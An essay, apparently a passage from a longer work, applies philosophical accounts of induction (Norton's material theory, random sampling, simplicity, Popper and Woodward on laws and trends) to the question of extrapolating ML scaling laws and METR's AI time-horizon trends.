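Norton, who traced the limits of the symmetry between green and grue, thinks that the search for a general rule is itself the mistake. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, starts from two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all bismuth does.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all wax does.

Inferring the melting point of an element from a few samples has the same form as inferring the melting point of wax from a few samples. Yet chemistry books report melting points based on the first kind of inference, while the second is weak. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain this difference would have "solved the problem of induction".

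Requiring that the samples come from a uniform group does not clearly repair the rule. Wax may be uniform in some respects, and even pieces of bismuth differ in shape and location. It is hard to define "uniform" without either mentioning something specific to bismuth or wax or saying that the inference works.

Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no similar fact holds for them. The fact about elements is the licensing fact for the first inference, and it justifies that inference even if the chemist never thinks of it. Norton includes the word "generally" because there are exceptions, such as sulfur, which has several forms with different melting points. The conclusion about bismuth is therefore very likely but not certain, and a chemist who knows about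 sulfur knows what sort of exception to look for.

A licensing fact also determines which properties of a sample to generalise. Norton's *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2014) gives another example, Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. From a single sample of about a tenth of a gram, she concluded that radium chloride crystals are long needles, like those of barium chloride. Her sample was also in Paris and at about room temperature, but she did not generalise those properties to all radium chloride. Nineteenth-century chemists had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, but they had established no similar rule about a substance's location.

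Russell shows how such a fact can work in logical form. A traveller arrives in Italy, meets her first Italian and hears him speak Italian. She concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Let $N(x,w)$ mean that person $x$ has nationality $w$, and $S(x,z)$ that $x$ speaks language $z$. Her background belief is then

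$$\forall w,x,y,z:\quad N(x,w)\wedge N(y,w)\wedge S(y,z)\;\rightarrow\; S(x,z)$$

The rule is that if two people share a nationality and one of them speaks a language, so does the other. Given this rule, one Italian who speaks Italian is enough to deduce that all Italians do. The rule is only roughly true, but no similar rule holds even roughly for nationality and first names. Russell requires evidence for the rule from outside the case in question, such as what people speak in France or Japan, because otherwise the rule would add nothing to the conclusion it is meant to support.

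Unlike Norton, Russell hoped for a procedure that would work in every domain, but both accounts face the same objection. The fact about elements is itself a generalisation, which chemists reached by examining many samples of many elements. That inference needs its own licensing fact, which needs another, and so on. Russell accepts that the chain ends in an induction that nobody can justify, and considers it progress to push that point further back.

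Norton thinks the objection does much less damage to his account than to a general rule. As Hume saw, defending a general rule by its past success is circular at the first step. Norton's account has no separate rule to defend, only facts, each of which scientists support with other facts in the ordinary course of their work. He leaves open where these chains of support end. This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it makes every induction depend on how much people already know about its subject. Chemists can trace a long chain of supporting facts for an induction about bismuth, while a developer can trace only a short one for an induction about a loss curve.

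A useful licensing fact for the developer would be that all runs with the same recipe lie on one simple curve, whatever their size. Outside evidence for this would come from whether small runs predicted large ones with earlier recipes. Caballero and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind, since their fits to smaller datasets predicted the loss on larger ones. But their experiment on addition is a clear exception, because its curve breaks sharply. Chemists can say which elements behave like sulfur, but nobody can yet give a similar list of recipes, although a theory of why loss follows a power law might eventually provide one. For now, the inference from small runs to large ones is stronger than the inference about wax and weaker than the one about bismuth.

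### Random samples

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, focus instead on how the data were sampled. They argue that a property does not have to be natural to be projectible if the sampling meets two conditions. The sample must be random, meaning that every possible sample of that size has the same chance of selection. Selecting an object must also not change its properties, a condition they call domain stability. The share of the sample that has a property will then probably be close to the share of the population that has it, because most large subsets of a population resemble it in this respect. This applies even to a contrived property such as "either green or both scratched and heavier than three grams".

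Thorn and Schurz tested how well this works by simulating samples of 100 things from a population of 10,000. They ran a million trials for each frequency of a property $G$ in the population. The average error was largest when half the population had $G$, at just under 0.04.

They then tried a grue-like property, $G^*$. A thing in the sample has $G^*$ if it has $G$, while a thing outside the sample has $G^*$ if it lacks $G$. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the population has $G$. About the same fraction of the sample will have $G^*$, but among the 99% of the population outside the sample the fraction is about $1 - f$. The error in projecting $G^*$ is therefore roughly

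$$0.99\,\lvert 2f - 1\rvert$$

If everything in the population has $G$ ($f = 1$), then everything in the sample has $G^*$ and nothing outside it does, so the error is 0.99.

A programmer could reverse these results by fixing which things have $G^*$ and letting $G$ depend on the sample. Thorn and Schurz grant this but reply that no one can make that choice for emeralds, because whether a stone is green depends only on the stone, while whether it is grue also depends on whether someone has examined it. Speakers of the grue language who disagree are mistaken about stones. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth appeals to similar conditions to argue that people have reason to think "all emeralds are grue" improbable before they have seen any emeralds.

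When the conditions fail, "grue" can be the better predicate to project. Suppose a dealer displays all his green emeralds before $t$ and keeps the blue ones in a safe until after $t$. All his emeralds are grue, and a customer who knew how he had chosen the display would be right to expect blue stones from the safe. Moreland argued in *On projecting grue* (1976) that nobody can rule out "grue" in advance, because projectibility depends on the ways in which a particular sample is random.

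Random sampling would help the developer within the fitted range. She could choose sizes at random between $C = 1$ and $C = 1{,}000$, find the proportion of runs that fall within 1% of the curve, and expect about the same proportion among other runs in that range. But this sampling argument does not apply to a run at $C = 10{,}000$, which had no chance of selection. It also does not apply to Epoch's trend line, which is based on all the record-setting models of a certain period, because the next record-setter comes after that period. Thorn and Schurz find that natural properties make projection more reliable when a sample is small, so a developer with only a few large runs still has to consider which kinds those runs belong to.

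### Simplicity

Scientists often rely on simplicity when they generalize beyond the population they have sampled. But tricks like writing a theory as $\Xi = 0$ can make any theory look simple. To rule them out, Scorzato requires a theory to list the quantities that people can measure directly and the precision of each measurement.

He argues that a direct measurement gives a central value and an unbroken range around it. A thermometer may read 20 °C, give or take a degree, but a single reading is never "either about 20 or about 30". When several quantities are measured at once, the range must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the range stays inside it.

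Suppose that someone first examines an emerald very close to time $t$, using a colour meter and a clock that may be off by a minute. In terms of colour and time, the result is one small box that covers green and the times within a minute of $t$. In the grue language, the box splits in two, because the emerald is grue if it was examined just before $t$ and bleen if it was examined just after. One larger box around both parts would be less precise, and keeping only one part would overstate the clock's precision.

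Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory $M$ as the length of its shortest equivalent version:

$$\mathcal{C}(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M}\ \text{length}\,[P(M')]$$

$P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in version $M'$. Two versions count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. $\Xi = 0$ generally fails this requirement, because nobody can measure $\Xi$ directly to the precision that the original theory allows. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, Scorzato prefers the one with lower complexity.

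Scorzato argues that building a device to detect grue would not restore the old symmetry, because people's choice of words does not change what their instruments can measure. The device would have to contain a colour meter and a clock, so its results near $t$ would split like everyone else's. A device that measured grue directly, and just as precisely, would need new laws of physics, which the grue theorist would have to add to the theory's assumptions.

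The proposal deals well with "grue" but less well with kinked curves. Grue causes trouble for measurement because it switches colour abruptly at $t$, whereas $C^*$ has no jump. An uncertainty range of 1,900 to 2,100 in $C$, which spans the kink at 2,000, becomes an unbroken range of 1,900 to 2,205 in $C^*$. The convexity requirement therefore gives no reason to reject $C^*$ or the kink it hides. The kink adds complexity only when the theory must also cover things like running times and electricity bills. These depend on $C$, so the theory would need both measures and a rule for converting between them.

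$L_1$ is simpler than $L_2$ because it has two adjustable numbers instead of three. If the developer's runs were the only evidence, Scorzato's rule would favour $L_1$. But evidence from other models favours a floor, and Scorzato keeps both theories when one is simpler and the other more accurate.

Scorzato tests his rule by whether it reproduces the choices on which scientists already agree, and he regards any demand for more than that as a return to Hume's problem. He does not claim that a simpler theory is more likely to be right about the future. His position is consistent, but most forecasters who prefer a simple curve do so because they expect it to hold, and his argument does not support that expectation.

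### What to check before extending a curve

Each account would have the developer check something different before she relied on her curve for a run at $C = 10{,}000$.

| Account | What to check |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Have other forecasters used these measures and this type of curve for long, and did their forecasts come true? |
| Natural kinds | Does the larger run share the recipe of the smaller ones, and does the curve reappear with other tokenizers, texts and network designs? |
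| Local facts | What fact about training makes small runs a guide to large ones, what outside evidence supports it, and what are its exceptions? |
| Random sampling | Could the planned run have been among the runs in the data? |
| Simplicity | Does a simpler curve fit equally well, in terms of quantities that people can measure directly? |

The sampling check is the easiest, and the developer's case clearly fails it, so she is extrapolating and has to rely on something else. The check for a licensing fact is the hardest, and the other accounts depend on such facts more than they seem to. Past use is evidence only if words that predict badly tend to fall out of use, kinds help only if their members share the property in question, and random sampling works only if choosing a stone doesn't change its colour. These are all facts about particular domains, which fits Norton's argument that every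 successful rule of induction relies on such facts somewhere. Without one, the developer may still find out that her curve is bad, but she has little reason to expect a loss of 1.89 rather than 1.75 at $C = 10{,}000$.

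## How the choice of measure affects what can be predicted

From the same runs, the developer could have recorded each model's exam score, or the length of the tasks it completes, instead of its loss. Each measure would have given her a different curve to extend. Goodman asked which predicates people may project from observed cases to new ones. In machine learning, most predicates are measurements, such as "has a loss of 1.9" or "has a time horizon of two hours", so his question becomes which measures a forecaster may extrapolate.

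A forecaster who generalises that "all As are B" chooses which models count as A and which measure defines B. Either choice can make a regularity appear or disappear.

### Loss and test scores

Researchers have looked for a simple curve that leads from loss to scores on downstream tasks. A common choice is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here $x$ is a model's loss on held-out ("validation") text, $y$ is its score on a task, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. If the formula holds, plotting $y$ against $e^{cx}$ gives a straight line, which a developer can extend from small models to large ones.

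Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, stayed close to such a line. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- inverse, where scores get worse as loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction along the way
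- noisy, where scores improve but with a lot of scatter
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay low and then climb steeply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate from its early part

These were well-known tests, so nobody can blame the result on an odd selection.

The horizontal axis also caused problems, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. For each test, they kept the models and their scores the same and changed only the validation text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, both groups of models lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4's web pages. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than the others at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation,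 the models trained on RedPajama seemed better when loss was measured on web pages and worse when it was measured on code.

Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, who used a different network design and worded some of the tests differently. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the older results but followed a clean curve in the newer ones. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the older results, because the newer models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

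The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, and a different set might have given 25% or 60%. It is still a strong reason not to assume that a task will follow the curve before anyone has checked that task in that setup.

### Which models count

The fall of loss with scale looks much more dependable than this, but it also depends on the choice of which runs to include. Before training, a developer has to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far the network's parameters move at each step. A bad setting can ruin a run, so the developer has to search for the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach.

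Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how many combinations of settings must be tried at each model size to find a scaling law that predicts well. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations at each size, they saw no law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law was clearly visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. Other refinements, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, made the law more precise but weren't needed for a recognisable law to appear.

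The reason is that small models are fussy. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. Someone who tries four random settings thus has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.079)^4 \approx 28\%$$

of getting that close with the smallest model, and about 73% with the larger one. The points at the small end of the plot will mostly be too high, by amounts that depend on luck, and a curve drawn through them describes the search as much as the models.

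Loss therefore falls as a power law with scale only for well-tuned models, or more exactly, only when it is the best loss available at each size. A collection of runs with haphazard settings is like the wax in Norton's contrast between bismuth and wax. It is a mixture, so one run tells you little about the next.

Even for well-tuned models, the law becomes less reliable farther from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to several separate samples of 128 runs each. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged farther away, mostly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor $E$. This uncertainty also affected their comparison of where in a network to put the layers that rescale its internal signals. One arrangement, called pre-norm, did better at every scale where the law was reliable. The other would overtake it at some size beyond those they tested if each arrangement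 had its own floor, but not if they shared one. This is the same choice as the earlier one between $L_1$ and $L_2$, but with real networks. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it was also easier to tune.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Choices like these once misled developers about how large to make their models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. Under Kaplan's rule, in which parameters grow roughly as the 0.73 power of compute, the developer would make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much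 text. Developers who followed the 2020 advice built models that were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

Both groups had fitted curves to real runs, and the curves looked good. Lourie and colleagues credit Tomer Porian and colleagues with tracing the discrepancy, in 2024, to a few choices of method. These included whether to tune the settings separately at each scale, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether to count embeddings, the part of the network that stores a list of numbers for each token, among the parameters.

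All of these affect small models most, and an error at one end of a line changes its slope. As an invented example of how counting does this, suppose a small model has 10 million parameters plus 10 million in its embeddings, and a large one has 1,000 million plus 50 million. The large model is 100 times the size of the small one without the embeddings, but about 52 times with them. Two researchers who counted parameters differently would therefore get different exponents from the same runs.

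This is in some tension with the 2026 experiments, in which six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. But a law can fit well under several definitions and still lead to different recommendations under each, as with "green" and "grue". Other researchers could at least resolve the disagreement over model size by training models by both rules and seeing which had the lower loss.

### Equal loss and equal ability

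If test scores follow loss so unreliably, it may seem odd that OpenAI proposes loss as a common measure of progress. Part of the answer comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and changed one ingredient at a time. For each setup they fitted a curve from validation loss to test loss:

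$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The two $E$ terms are floors, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted parameters. Test loss here is the model's loss on the correct answer when given a test question.

Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of text it reads at once had almost no effect on this curve. Changing the tokenizer or even the basic design of the network moved it only a little, while changing the training data moved it a lot. Four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, illustrate the small effect of network design and the large effect of training data. Llama and Mamba are very different designs, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages chosen for educational value.

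| Design | Training data | Average validation loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |

All four models have nearly the same validation loss. With the same data, the two designs also have similar test losses, though less so for FineWeb-Edu. With different data, test loss differs by 0.7 or more.

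Two models that learned from the same data and have the same loss can be expected to have the same test loss, which is close to the kind of fact the previous accounts require to justify a prediction. Mayilvahanan and colleagues identify two likely exceptions. They saw some deviation in models that use the same weights for their input and output layers, and they cite a training method that deepens the network gradually and seems to produce a different curve.

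The finding is compatible with the 39% result. The correspondence between loss and ability lets a developer transfer a result from one model to another at the same loss, while the 39% result concerns predicting results at a lower loss, which worked for 18 of 46 tasks. This prediction is harder because a fixed relation between loss and ability can have any shape. Two models with a loss of 0.70 may be equally good at mathematics, but if nobody has yet trained a model to that loss, nobody knows how good they would be. Loss on the correct answer also changes more smoothly than a score. In the 2025 comparisons of C4 with RedPajama, the training data differed too, and the correspondence does not hold when the data differ.

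Lourie and colleagues rely on the correspondence in their 2026 work and accept this limit. They want to know which of two designs reaches any given loss more efficiently, and they can compare the designs without knowing what a model will be able to do at that loss. A safety forecaster usually does need to know this. She also has to account for developers changing their data from one model to the next, and for the training that follows pretraining, which the correspondence does not cover.

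### Sudden abilities

Researchers have long disagreed about the breakthrough pattern. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, they can't be predicted from the performance of small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

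| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who recorded the loss would have anticipated the improvement.

The jump is real. If the ten tokens are a password or a line of code, nine correct ones may be worth nothing, so the last column is the one that matters. The smooth measure is useful because she can extrapolate it and then convert the result, but the conversion magnifies errors. If she forecasts 90% accuracy per token and might be off by 3 points either way, her forecast for the whole answer could be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

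With multiple-choice questions, the conversion from loss to accuracy can fail altogether. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 30% while its probability for a wrong answer rises from 12% to 35%, its loss on the right answer drops from 2.3 to 1.2, but it still chooses the wrong one. Something similar may explain a result that Mayilvahanan and colleagues report for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mamba's test loss followed the fitted curve as well there as elsewhere, but the model never did better than chance.

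Later work gives some support to both sides. Reviewing it in October 2026, Lourie and colleagues conclude that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity in downstream scores but not all of it. Their earlier paper cites experiments by Rosie Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent". If one measure always rises when another does, switching between them can make a gradual rise look abrupt, but it can't turn a rise into a fall. Rescaling therefore can't explain inverse and nonmonotonic tasks.

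The measures that extrapolate well tend to be the ones furthest from what a developer wants to know. Each step towards a more useful measure, from loss, to loss on the right answer, to whole tasks completed, makes prediction somewhat harder.

### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon is an attempt at a measure that grows regularly and also means something to people outside the field. It depends on measurements of both people and models, and most of its uncertainty comes from the measurements of people.

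*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data behind METR's plot up to May 2026. The data covered 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Typically about four software engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

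These times are rough. In a March research note, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. It also noted that the longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, because a time is more likely to be among the longest if error has inflated it.

Long tasks were also scarce. The 2025 post *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for that year's best models. As of March 2026, no task was longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

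With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends on details that should matter little. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results describe a better model. The formula fits one S-shaped curve to tasks of every length, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there were no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct this. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours, as one would expect for a better model.

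Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set, also cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from losing its high scores on a handful of research tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks and suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of formula.

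It is also unclear whether human time is the right measure. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts quite well whether a model will fail it. Nguyen and Fithian note that it predicted failure much less well when METR tried it on video tasks, and when another group tried it on a broad range of economically useful work. For "work in general", there may be no regular relationship between human time and model failure for a time horizon to summarize.

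### Levels and doubling times

A reanalysis from 29 November 2026 suggests that the trend is still useful despite the uncertainty in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final results, including the failed attempts and the guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were far less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

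Logarithms explain the contrast. If every human time is too long by the same factor $k$, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, and

$$\log(kh) = \log k + \log h$$

The whole line moves up by $\log k$, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same. So METR's data can support a claim about the rate of progress even if the level remains uncertain.

Someone comparing two models on METR's tasks can ignore $k$, since it affects both equally, but someone predicting when models will be able to do a week of a real hacker's work has to account for it. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling makes the predicted date wrong by five months.

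An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its best engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short. A task that takes a typical engineer time $t$ would have a recorded time of roughly $k\,t^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ below 1, and the slope of the line would be $\gamma$ times its true value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 118. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

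A rate that is stable under these variations may still change with the measure. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it tested a slightly different group of models on the new set. The difference is bigger in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which replaces the fixed 50% success rate with a comparison to people. People fail long tasks too, so the post defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate drops to that of humans. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's definition over the same period.

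A simplified calculation shows how one set of results can give two such different rates. Say that the model's success curve has slope $\beta$ and the human curve has a gentler slope $\delta$, and that both slopes stay fixed as models improve. The point where the curves cross then moves, on a logarithmic scale, faster than the 50% horizon by a factor of

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta - \delta}$$

If $\delta$ is 72% of $\beta$, this is about 3.6, the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. As the two slopes get closer, the crossing point grows without bound, even if models improve no faster than before. The crossing point is therefore a poor quantity to extrapolate, though the comparison with people may be sensible.

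### Constant rates and the vertical axis

The common description of METR's trend, that AI is improving at a constant rate, is true only if the vertical axis is logarithmic. Here is an imaginary series of models whose horizon doubles in every period. The last column assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Period | 50% horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Success rate on 4-hour tasks |
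|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – | 23% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 | 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 16 | 1 | 86% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours and constant when measured in doublings. The rise in success on 4-hour tasks has been slowing since period 3. Each column describes the same models.

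As with $C^*$, a forecaster can make any steadily rising trend straight by stretching the axis. A straight line is therefore weak evidence if someone chose the axis to produce it. It is better evidence if they chose the axis for another reason, or if later models also fall on the line.

Different practical questions call for different measures. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, since a model that needs help half as often may need more of it each time. Some work also requires success rates of 98% or more. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 98% horizon of about 10 minutes if the S-shaped formula held at such high success rates, though METR's own tests suggest it doesn't quite.

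Another approach is to look for a scale on which equal steps are equally hard for the models. Nguyen and Fithian did this by estimating each task's difficulty from how 26 models had performed on it, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot.

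Their method also gives each model an ability score, where equal steps mean equal changes in the log-odds of success. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the method's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore be a regularity in ability, converted to hours on a scale that is slightly wrong in the middle.

That would support the trend as a record of progress but weaken forecasts in hours. To turn a predicted ability into a predicted horizon, a forecaster has to know how difficulty rises with human time, and nobody has measured this beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty rises little beyond that point, horizons will jump from days to weeks while models improve at their usual pace, but if it rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found a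 similar uncertainty when he fitted four reasonable models of growth to METR's results. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

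## Regularities in training and trends over time

The growth models that Moss compared all relate the time horizon to release date. Extra compute lowers a model's loss, but a release date has no effect on what a model can do. Scaling fits and evaluation trends therefore fail for different reasons, even when they look equally smooth.

### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws that social scientists could use to predict its course. He thought that people who believed this had confused laws with trends. Under a law, a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is only a movement in one direction at a particular time and place. Popper's example was population growth, which can go on for centuries and then change within a decade. He accepted that trends exist and that people can sometimes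 explain them, but he objected to extending a trend without asking whether the conditions behind it will last.

A scaling fit is not quite a law in this sense, because it holds for one training recipe over a limited range. The philosopher James Woodward proposes a less demanding test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He asks whether a generalisation stays true when someone intervenes on one of its quantities, which means changing that quantity without affecting the result by any other route. A generalisation is invariant over the range of such changes for which it holds. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the metal starts to deform. Within that limit, an engineer can use the rule to predict what will happen if she hangs a heavier weight. A falling barometer is also a good sign of a storm, but that relationship fails the test because turning the needle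 by hand doesn't cause a storm.

A scaling fit is like the rule about the spring, since a developer can change the compute and the loss will change as the formula predicts. An evaluation trend is more like the barometer. People can still forecast the weather with a barometer because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Similarly, release dates can predict scores as long as whatever has been improving the models keeps improving them at the same pace.

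Some simple mathematics shows how the two kinds of regularity fit together. Suppose that loss follows the power law $L = 3\,C^{-k}$ with $k = 0.05$, and that a company's training compute $C$ grows over time. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time $t$ gives

$$\frac{d\ln L}{dt} = -k\,\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The speed of the trend is the exponent of the law multiplied by the growth rate of compute, so a change in that growth rate breaks the trend even if the law stays the same. If the company doubles its compute every year, its loss falls by 3.4% a year. If it then multiplies its compute by 128 every year, its loss falls by about 21.5% a year, and the line becomes seven times steeper on a logarithmic axis.

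Better methods have a similar effect, because they let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. If they make each unit of compute worth $M$ units under the old methods, the developer's "effective compute" is $C \times M$, and

$$\frac{d\ln L}{dt} = -k\,(g_C + g_M)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_M$ are the growth rates of $\ln C$ and $\ln M$. If the law has a floor $E$, the same equation holds for the excess loss $L - E$. With steady growth in compute and methods, the excess loss then falls by a fixed fraction each year, so the yearly drop in loss gets smaller. A loss curve that gets steeper over time is therefore a sign that something other than time has changed.

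### Conditions behind a trend

The growth rate $g_C$ depends on spending and on the supply of chips, buildings and electricity. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from around the release of GPT-5, forecast that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt campuses. This forecast depends on construction projects, so an investor or a power company could make it wrong.

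The growth rate $g_M$ depends on methods, and experiments can measure it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected the publicly known training recipes and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss. For models trained with $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If those two gains multiply, methods improved about 44-fold over the six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

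These runs are interventions in Woodward's sense, because Patel and Han changed the data while keeping the recipe fixed, and changed the recipe while keeping the data fixed. They show that a forecaster can split an evaluation trend into components and test each one separately. But the models were tiny and the recipes were public, so $g_M$ inside a leading company may be very different.

Popper would have been sceptical of any forecast of $g_M$. He argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full requires having already made it. Forecasters can reply that they predict only the pace of discoveries, not their content. Epoch's line for September 2026 came within a point of the outcome without specifying any new method. This is a good reply, but the pace of discovery is also a trend, which depends on how many people are looking, what tools they have,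 and how hard the remaining problems are.

Companies also choose to train models on tasks that customers pay for and that a computer can mark automatically, so a test outside those areas may show a different trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that capability indexes may be biased towards straight lines because new benchmarks appear in reaction to new models and developers then target those benchmarks. If so, part of the regularity comes from how quickly people replace tests, and that part is an artifact of the kind Buckner describes.

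### Three trends that became faster

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold each year. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He described this as somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster". In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

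By 2026, extending the original trend would have predicted progress later than it happened. In January, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her own median to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace continued. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within two months METR had measured Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In November the best public models reached up to 27 hours, close to her median, though the comparison is loose because METR had moved to new and harder tasks.

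Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain why the doubling time halved, since ErnestScribbler's variations changed it by less than 10%. The scale could explain some of the change, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Horizons would therefore have risen unusually quickly through that range. But the fastest growth came later, when the horizon was already several hours.

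The highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running comments that now extends to late 2026, describes a clear break at that point, with a fairly constant slope both before and after.

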